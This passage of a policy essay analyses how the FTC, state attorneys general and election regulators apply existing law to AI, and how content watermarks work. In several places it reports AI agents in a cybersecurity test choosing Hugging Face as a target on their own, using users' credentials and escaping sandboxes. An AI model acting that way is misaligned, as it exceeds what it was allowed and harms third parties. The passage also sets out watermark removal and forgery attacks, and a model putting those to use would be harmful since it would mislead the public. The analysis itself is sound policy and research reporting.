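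Vaguer promises are harder to enforce. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission". Courts often dismiss such language as puffery, general praise that no reasonable buyer relies on. The complaint also cites posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, a claim that a court can check against what the product does.

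Deception law gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them. A company that publishes a detailed safety plan takes on more legal risk than one that publishes nothing. Candid warnings about danger may also protect a company, because it is harder to mislead people about a risk that the chief executive repeatedly describes in public.

Damage by a rogue agent fits consumer protection law less well. OpenAI did not mislead Hugging Face, so the FTC would have to argue unfairness. An unfairness claim can cover injury to people who are not the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and an appeals court held the website's operator responsible for the strangers' injury. The FTC could argue that Hugging Face's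 users were in the same position, because OpenAI's agents used their login credentials and the users could not have known that a test was under way.

OpenAI would have two good answers. The first is that most of the known harm fell on a company, Hugging Face, which is a less natural fit as a consumer than the small businesses the FTC has sometimes treated that way. The second is that testing a model's hacking ability benefits everyone who has to defend a network. The FTC would reply that the test would have had the same benefit in a secure sandbox.

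Dangerous internal use of AI may involve no consumer. Suppose a developer lets a model write much of the code for its successor and barely monitors it. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so nobody has been hurt, and the company has made no sale or promise about this work. The commission's 1980 statement on unfairness excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms", though it accepts that a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough. An FTC lawyer could argue that the developer is creating such a risk. A judge would then have to find that a loss of control over AI is a concrete and significant risk, on which experts disagree, and treat everyone who might suffer from it as a consumer.

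### What the FTC can demand, order and collect

The FTC can investigate conduct that it has no power to punish. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The recipient can ask the commission to narrow the demand, and the FTC has to go to court to enforce it if the recipient refuses to comply. The material only has to be relevant to a possible violation, and judges usually interpret relevance broadly. The FTC could therefore obtain records about training or internal use to check a company's public claims about safety, even if the training itself broke no law.

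Section 6(b) of the act lets the commission require companies to report on their business without suspecting them of anything. The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) describes orders that nine companies received on October 28, giving them 45 days to report how they use personal data to set prices and pay. In 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders about investments and competition to OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their large investors and partners. It could send all frontier developers a similar order about containment and internal use. Such an order might be the FTC's best tool for learning about catastrophic risk, because the agency would not first need a theory of who had been deceived.

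If the FTC finds a violation, the case usually ends in a consent order, a settlement that the company accepts without admitting fault. These orders often last 20 years. In data security cases they typically require a security program and regular checks by an outside assessor. They can also apply to trained models. A 2021 order required Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled its users, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed from their photos. A consent order with a frontier developer could require outside inspection of its sandboxes, which Congress has not managed to require by statute.

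An order that a company fights has to be more precise than one it accepts. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order to maintain a "reasonable" data security program because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to keep AI agents under "reasonable" control could fail for the same reason. The commission would have to specify the controls, and it has much less experience with AI containment than with passwords and firewalls.

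The FTC also has limited power to make companies pay. For decades it asked courts to make them repay consumers under Section 13(b) of the act, which mentions only injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned an award of about $1.3 billion against a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not allow this. The FTC can still seek repayment if a company breaks a specific trade rule. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case and then prove in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation when a company breaks an existing order, as in the case that led Facebook to pay $5 billion in 2019. A developer with no order against it may therefore have to do little more after its first serious failure than pay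 its lawyers and promise to improve.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer. A source cited in The Indian Express said the commission took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. That would mean the break-in did not start the inquiry, though it and later incidents seem to have shaped it.

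On October 14 the commission sent each of the two companies a civil investigative demand more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the commission asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials and privacy policies. These requests fit the two legal tests. Marketing shows what a company promised, and internal records show whether it kept the promise and whether it exposed people to injury they could not avoid.

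Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the same day the company presented its plans for a stock market listing. An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not name, had also received such demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, but a consumer case could affect model design if it ended in a consent order.

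The inquiry also includes METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the break-in, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Section 5 generally does not cover nonprofits, but the FTC can demand evidence from anyone who may have it, so METR may be a witness. METR's evidence could give the commission a better account of the incidents than the companies' own reports, but demanding it could also make developers warier of letting outside investigators in.

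Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at a Reuters event in September that he avoids "anthropomorphizing" AI tools, and that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that he also suggested developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. This approach prevents a company from blaming its model. But the view that agents only follow instructions doesn't explain the July break-in well, since OpenAI had told its agents to solve a test and they chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. A regulator who thinks the main problem is bad instructions may ask for the prompts and overlook the training that made the agents behave this way.

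Infobae reports that by November 4 the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony. FTC inquiries can take years. In 2023 the agency sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about the company's security practices, handling of personal data and model development, and by the end of 2025 it had not announced a case as a result.

### Florida's attempt to stop model development

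State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC and asked for more. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot output and cited at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

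In the original suit, Florida argues that OpenAI marketed its product, ChatGPT, as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged suicides, helped people plan killings and collected children's data. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, violations of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to the state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

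In a 39-page motion on September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a much broader order, a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also keep ChatGPT from minors in Florida and bar OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that company leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

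Much of Florida's evidence comes from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the motion cites Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans can control them. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These statements help Florida argue that the danger is real, though they weaken any claim that OpenAI hid it.

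If a judge granted the whole request, a law about trade practices would give Florida stronger control over frontier AI than any other American government has. That control would cover training and internal use, where Section 5 is weakest. But the statute's injunction provision is "effective throughout the state", as Tom's Hardware points out, and OpenAI has its headquarters in California. The remedy also goes far beyond the wrong in the original suit. A court that finds that OpenAI misled Florida parents can order it to stop, but that doesn't necessarily let the court supervise research on models those parents have never used.

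A narrower order would be easier to defend. Florida could ask the court to bar OpenAI from offering a new model in the state until an independent body had approved it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California set conditions on pork sold there even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. Under that order, OpenAI could still train the model and use it internally.

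OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed the motion. The company said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry. Under Florida's proposal, someone outside the company would decide when training could resume. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in late October, mentions the motion but no ruling on it.

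### The eight state suits

On October 14, the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts. According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the attorneys general come from both parties. Kris Kobach of Kansas said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath."

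The states use much the same theory as Florida. They say OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to encourage emotional dependence, and that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice about medicine, self-harm and violence. They ask for financial penalties and changes to the product. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before then. If so, OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed some of what the states want changed. The states reply that nobody has shown the current version to be safer.

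The states in these suits also cite rogue agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". They argue that OpenAI let people believe it tested its products adequately while it cut corners on safety. This argument links frontier risk to deception better than Florida's does, because consumers heard the promise about testing and a court can check it.

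Reports disagree about how many of the states want limits on development. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* says only Arkansas seeks to restrict advanced testing and self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards. The Free Press Journal attributes a similar demand to the states in general, with an exception if OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. TheWrap's account is more likely to be right because it is more specific. Either way, the request has the same weakness as Florida's, since most of the alleged injury comes from conversations with a chatbot already on sale.

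The states have some advantages over the FTC. *AMG* limits only the federal commission, and many state laws allow fines for a first violation. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which adds up quickly for a product with millions of users. Nine separate cases are also expensive to defend and hard to predict, so OpenAI has a reason to settle. Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety measures after a group of states sued it. A settlement with OpenAI could include outside checks on model development that no court would have ordered. But attorneys general who describe the harm as harm to children will probably bargain hardest for child safety terms, and may give up the clauses on self-improving models to get them.

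### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC can also use the same ban on deception against state regulation. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on "suppression of accuracy" that would treat some state-required changes to AI output as deceptive. The idea came from an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones. The order told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Its main example was Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the order claimed might force models to give false results.

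The argument follows the steps of the deception test. People who ask a model a question expect the most accurate answer it can give. If the developer has made the model less accurate to even out results between racial groups, without telling users, the answer is likely to mislead them. Users may act on the answer, so the change is material. A state law that requires the change would then require what federal law prohibits, and federal law prevails in a direct conflict.

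The argument has some force in an extreme case. If a state made chatbots give false crime statistics, users who trusted the answers would be deceived, whatever the state's motive. But most state laws on AI discrimination deal with decisions about jobs, loans and housing, where it is less clear what accuracy means. A hiring model trained on a company's past choices may accurately predict whom the company would have hired, and so repeat the company's prejudices. Changing the model could make it better at predicting who can do the job.

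Critics can also argue that a company could obey both laws by telling users about the adjustment. Deception depends on what people believe, and disclosure can correct a false belief, so the conflict with state law may never arise. The commission's authority to override state law is also doubtful. The FTC Act has no clause that expressly displaces state law, and in 1979 an appeals court refused to let the commission override state laws broadly even through a formal rule, which has more force than a policy statement. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have also had to decide for themselves what "deceptive" means.

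Even so, the statement could have an effect without any court accepting its reasoning. A company that dislikes a state law could cite the statement in a lawsuit, and a legislator might drop a bill to avoid the fight. The consequences for frontier oversight depend on how the FTC defines suppression. Laws that require safety plans or incident reports do not change a model's output, but a law might require models to withhold accurate instructions for making a pathogen. A model that openly refused to give them would not deceive the user. Few people would want the FTC to protect a suspected terrorist, but a model that secretly gave one wrong instructions would be harder to defend under the commission's theory.

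### How Colorado uses the word "deceptive"

Colorado's legislature replaced the 2024 law in 2026. Like the old law, the new one makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. In an ordinary deception case, the attorney general must show that a company's conduct was misleading. Under a statute like this one, the attorney general only has to show that the company broke a duty the statute imposes. If a company fails to give someone a required notice, for example, the state does not have to show that the person was misled.

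With this label, the legislature also does not need to create a regulator. The attorney general already enforces the consumer act and can issue subpoenas, ask courts for injunctions and seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The office can start work as soon as the law takes effect, though it may have few people who understand AI.

Colorado wrote its original act for software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, so the state's AI debate has mostly been about the people affected by those decisions. But a state could use the same technique for other duties, such as by requiring frontier developers to report escapes from a sandbox and declaring failure to report a deceptive trade practice. The attorney general would then have authority over an internal test that no consumer ever saw. Section 5 limits the FTC because the section's wording is general, and a legislature can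 avoid those limits by writing specific duties.

A company might have to adjust a model to comply with Colorado's law and then face a federal claim, under the FTC's proposal, that the adjustment deceives people. Both governments call the conduct they oppose deceptive because their existing enforcers have power to act against deception.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration argues that enforcing current law can deal with AI without new regulation. In September, Trump wrote that he would "only encourage AI" and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies "will rein things in if we have to". The Indian Express reports that people close to the administration have made the same argument about the FTC.

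This view has serious arguments behind it. General laws do not go out of date when the technology changes, whereas a statute that defines a frontier model by its computing power may. The FTC built a body of data security law case by case, and companies learned from its orders what it expected. It could open an inquiry in the summer of 2026 without waiting for Congress, and the states could sue in October. Enforcement after the fact also leaves harmless uses of AI alone, while rules on training might restrict them.

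The events of 2026 are evidence against relying on consumer protection law. The FTC had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but nothing in Section 5 required the company to tell the commission about the escapes in May and June. The subpoenas went out twelve weeks after the disclosure. The Justice Department also faces a gap, because the federal hacking law requires intent.

In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must report safety incidents immediately and fix them. The administration seems to have recognized that existing law did not require such reports, since the announcement would otherwise have been unnecessary. Because no statute backs the new duty, a company could challenge it, and a later president could drop it.

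Enforcement also depends on who holds office. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that two Republicans now fill a commission designed for five. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after a White House plan called for a review of FTC orders that might burden AI innovation. Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. Whether or not that is fair, companies cannot easily plan for a standard that officials define only when they choose a target. Officials can enforce a statute selectively too, but it at least gives every developer the same duties in advance.

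The argument would be stronger if the administration fully accepted the states as part of existing enforcement. The states' suits rest on general consumer laws, which the December 2025 order does not directly target, and they seek much more than the FTC has sought. But the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Colorado's law, which puts specific AI duties into a consumer statute, is the kind the order was meant to discourage.

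Existing law works best where a company has lied to its customers or injured them, and it may produce a consent order that requires outside inspection of a frontier developer. It cannot require a safety plan from a company that has broken no law, and it gives no official the power to approve a model before training or internal use. The FTC also has to divide its attention among many other markets. Chris Mufarrige, Trump's nominee for a third seat, already runs the agency's consumer protection work. At his confirmation hearing, he promised more cases on deceptive pricing, and senators questioned him about Google's AI search in schools.

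## Deepfakes: election regulators and watermarking mandates

Consumer protection law deals mainly with companies that mislead their own customers. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of something that never happened, and the people it fools often have no dealings with the company that built the AI. When those people are voters, officials turn to election law and to the rules for telephones and broadcasting. Legislators have also tried requiring AI companies to mark what their systems generate so that other people can recognize it as AI-made.

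### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call that used an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that the voice told them to stay home from the primary. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with commercial software.

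The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, had no AI law to apply, but it could apply the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Eighteen days after the calls, on February 8, the commission ruled unanimously that this phrase covers AI-generated voices. The restrictions apply even if a live agent controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

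*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal if the caller follows the rules for other artificial voices, which usually means getting consent first. The FCC (2024) therefore exaggerated when it announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, so it was already studying the subject two months before the famous case. Its ruling also extended the law only slightly, since a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The Supreme Court has since weakened such rulings by holding in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's reading of this statute, though few are likely to disagree with it on cloned voices.

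The largest penalty was the $6 million the FCC fined Kramer in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID on the calls, an offense that had little to do with AI. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had agreed to pay $1 million the month before. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in 2025. None of these cases was against the company whose software cloned Biden's voice, because the telephone rules apply to callers and carriers. Those rules would not have applied to Kramer if he had posted the recording on social media.

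### Two commissions and one political ad

In July 2023, six months before the robocall, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, for a rule on deepfakes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), the group wanted the FEC to treat a malicious deepfake of a candidate as "fraudulent misrepresentation". Federal law already bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Public Citizen argued that a campaign does this when it uses AI to make an opponent appear to say something they never said.

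The commission took more than a year to answer. On September 19, 2024, it voted 3 to 1, with two abstentions, against writing a new rule, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* from AAPC, the trade association of American political consultants. The commissioners then voted 5 to 1 for an interpretive rule, which states how an agency reads existing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* quotes the commission's view that the old provision is "technology neutral" and so covers AI. The commission would apply the provision case by case, according to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024).

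The commissioners disagreed about how much their interpretive rule had done. The Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, warned reporters that it added no new prohibition. Two Democrats, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), welcomed it in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124* as clarity at a critical time, but also called it a small piece of the puzzle.

The FCC and the FEC each announced that an old statute covered a new technology, but the announcements differed in effect because the statutes apply to different people. The telephone law applies to anyone who places a call, while the ban on posing as an opponent applies only to candidates and people working for them. The ban does not cover a supporter who makes a fake video on his own, or an AI developer.

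By then the two agencies were also fighting over disclosure. In May 2024 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed that television and radio stations ask whether a political ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, tell the audience. Cable and satellite companies would have had a similar duty for their own programming. She had a basis for the proposal because the FCC already required stations to identify who pays for political ads.

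Cooksey objected that the FCC would be invading the FEC's jurisdiction over campaign advertising. But Ellen Weintraub, the FEC's Democratic vice chair, supported the FCC, and the dispute followed party lines inside both agencies. Brendan Carr, a Republican on the FCC, objected that viewers who saw a notice on an ad on television but not online might conclude that the online version was real. The FCC had no authority to require notices online. It voted along party lines in July to seek public comment. Carr became its chairman in January 2025, and the commission never adopted the proposal.

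### An election agency without a quorum

The FEC needs four of its six members to make decisions, and by May 2025 it had only three. Two had resigned early that year, and Trump had removed a third, Weintraub. Another resignation in October left only two members, both Democrats. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026), the agency's staff could still publish financial reports, answer candidates' questions and receive complaints during the midterm campaign, but the agency could not open investigations, impose fines, write rules or issue formal legal advice. In the 12 months before it lost its quorum, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties.

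In July 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, who later sponsored the Stop Rogue AI Act, asked the FEC and two departments to press AI companies about chatbots that might give voters false information. The FEC lacked a quorum, and Shana Broussard, one of its two remaining commissioners, replied that it "cannot proceed". She had already asked for more commissioners in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), ideally six but at least four.

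Even a full commission might not have been able to do much about the chatbots. Its statute covers how campaigns raise and spend money and how candidates misrepresent one another, not chatbots that give the wrong election date. The lawmakers sent the problem to the election agency, though the FTC probably had a stronger claim to jurisdiction.

The Federal Election Commission may soon regain its quorum. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports that a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees on December 1, with Democrats opposed. The full Senate is likely to confirm them before Democrats take control in January. They would face a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. A complaint about a deepfake ad would have to compete with those cases for attention. The law also requires four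 votes for enforcement, so any one member of a four-member commission could block action on the complaint.

### What the courts have done with state deepfake laws

States have passed much broader laws than the FEC was willing to attempt. California adopted two in September 2024. AB 2839 barred people from distributing "materially deceptive" AI-made or altered media that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. AB 2655 required large online platforms to block such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued minutes after the governor signed the bills, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

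Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839 in August 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections and mentioned the New Hampshire calls as an example of the danger. But the First Amendment protects most political speech, including much false speech, so the state also had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect elections.

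The state failed at that step for several reasons. The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, which Judge Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination. It let any recipient of a video sue, even if the video had not harmed them. It exempted parody only if the creator added a label, which would have filled the screen in many videos and, in Mendez's words, "would kill the joke". Whether a video harms a candidate can also depend on who watches it. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

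Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could prohibit false statements about when, where and how to vote, or it could limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered actual harm. The New Hampshire robocall might fall under the first kind of law if its drafters included calls that mislead people about the consequences of voting, but the Harris parody would not. Research on actual deepfakes gives this approach some support. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in about half of them. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. However, their sample came from cases that had already attracted attention, so it is weak evidence about targeted phone calls that nobody reported.

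Mendez blocked AB 2655 for a different reason. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), he held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrides the state law. Section 230, a federal law passed in 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Because of this holding, Mendez did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California has asked a federal appeals court to reverse the decision.

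Both injunctions protect only the parties that sued. AB 2839 remains law for everyone else, although California would have trouble enforcing it after this ruling. In early 2026, a federal judge blocked a similar law in Hawaii. The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* quotes her finding that the law discriminated by content and by speaker, because it exempted broadcasters and cable companies.

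Minnesota's law has lasted longer. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake near an election without the depicted person's consent if the sharer knows it is fake, or recklessly disregards whether it is, and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Offenders can go to jail, and under a 2024 amendment, candidates who break the law forfeit their office. Kohls also challenged this law, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without a label. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block it. Colloton (2026) explains in *Kohls v. Ellison* that Kohls had no standing to sue because he labels his videos as parody, so nobody could reasonably take them for real. Franson, who had voted for the law, had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction.

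The court left the constitutional question open. On that question, Minnesota submitted an expert declaration to show that free debate cannot correct deepfakes, but the declaration cited a nonexistent article that ChatGPT had invented, and the trial judge excluded it, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Mapping AI Policy*, told ABC News that he was "almost positive" the courts would strike the law down (ABC News' *Elon Musk's X sues to overturn Minnesota political deepfakes ban*).

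Elon Musk's company X has also sued Minnesota. The trial judge rejected its Section 230 claim in 2025 because X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). The intent requirement that blocked this claim would also make X hard to prosecute. X amended its suit, and Minnesota asked the judge to dismiss it in September 2026 (Rothauser 2026, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

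All of these election rules apply to those who speak or carry speech, such as callers, candidates, television stations, platforms and people sharing videos. Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of real people from their photographs, goes further and covers the companies that provide the AI. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports a penalty of up to $500,000. In October, an appeals court issued a one-sentence order, without reasons, suspending the law while Musk's AI company challenges it. Even this law covers only one kind of image that a model can produce, so it would not let Minnesota ask how the company tests its models for anything else.

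### How content marks work

Requiring marks on AI-generated content appeals to legislators who have seen courts block election laws, because a mark does not stop anyone from speaking.

Signed metadata is information attached to a file, such as the name of the program that made it and the date. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a program creates an image, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It then signs the hash and the other information with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since. But the record is stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites delete it from uploaded files.

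A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, software changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, but a detector can find the changes. Text has no pixels, so its watermark has to be in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer, Tom Goldstein and colleagues at the University of Maryland described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

A language model writes by scoring every word in its vocabulary and choosing among those that score well. (Strictly, it chooses tokens, which can be parts of words.) Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous word and a secret key to pick a random set of "green" words, say 25 percent of the vocabulary, and raises their scores slightly. The model then chooses green words more often than it otherwise would, but where only one word makes sense, it still uses that word. Readers don't notice the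 pattern because the set changes at every step.

To check a text, someone with the key works out the green set at each position and counts how many of the words are green. A person writing without the key will use green words about 25 percent of the time by accident. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green words found, T is the total number of words and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose a text has 200 words and 90 of them are green. Chance alone would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. The score is therefore (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. An unmarked text would have less than a one in a billion chance of scoring this high, if its words behaved like independent draws. Texts with many repeated phrases break that assumption and need a correction.

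Editing weakens the signal quickly. Suppose someone replaces half of the words at random. A word's color depends on the word before it, so the original color survives only where both words do, about a quarter of the time. The expected green count drops from 90 to about 60, and the score to 1.6. About 6 percent of unmarked texts would score at least that high, so a teacher or a court could not rely on such a score. Longer texts help because the score grows with the square root of the length. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase marked text heavily and could still detect the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

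### Tests of robustness and adoption

Deliberate attacks damage watermarks more than ordinary editing does. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested an attack called UnMarker on several image watermarks. It needs no access to the detector and no knowledge of the watermarking method. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43 percent of images.

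Forgery may be a worse problem than removal. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich showed that, for less than $50, an attacker could learn the patterns of several text watermarks by sending ordinary queries to a watermarked model. The attacker could then remove the watermark or add it to other text, with an average success rate above 80 percent. A forger could use this to make a politician's genuine statement look machine-made.

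Marks can still be useful if most people do not attack them, but companies have to apply them and websites have to show them. Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University examined 50 widely used image generators in *Missing the Mark* (2025) and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38 percent. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* tested whether platforms show the marks by uploading a marked AI video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open. The publication Indicator tested more than 500 posts that month and found that platforms labeled only about 30 percent.

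These results date from before marking was legally required. They suggest that a law aimed only at AI developers would achieve little, because platforms can discard marks that developers have applied correctly.

### California's marking law and Article 50

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and amended it in 2025 with AB 853. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers marking. The main duties for AI developers under both laws started on August 2, 2026, after California delayed its date by seven months.

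| | California: SB 942 as amended by AB 853 | European Union: Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Makers of generators with more than 1 million monthly users that the public can use in California | Providers of AI systems that generate synthetic content, of any size |
| Content | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| What they must do | Add a hidden mark naming the company, the system and its version, with the time and a unique identifier; offer users a visible label; provide a free detection tool | Make outputs detectable as artificial through a machine-readable mark, as far as technically feasible |
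| Duties on others | Large platforms must show marks and not knowingly strip them; sites that host models must not knowingly offer unmarked generators; camera makers must offer signed metadata | People and organizations using AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
| Enforcement | State attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels; $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation | National authorities and, for some systems, the European Commission's AI Office; fines up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
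| Dates | August 2, 2026 for generators; January 1, 2027 for platforms and hosting sites; January 1, 2028 for cameras | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |

California's law is more specific, and it covers the platforms that failed the tests in 2025. It excludes text, which is the hardest content to mark reliably. The European rule covers text and lets companies choose the technique. To help them, the Commission organized a voluntary code of practice. Under the first draft, published in December 2025, companies would combine several kinds of marking because no single technique was good enough.

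California's penalties are much lower than Europe's. A company that ignored California's law for a year might owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day. That would hardly matter to OpenAI or Google, though it might matter to a small company with a popular image app. The European maximum could reach billions of euros for the largest companies.

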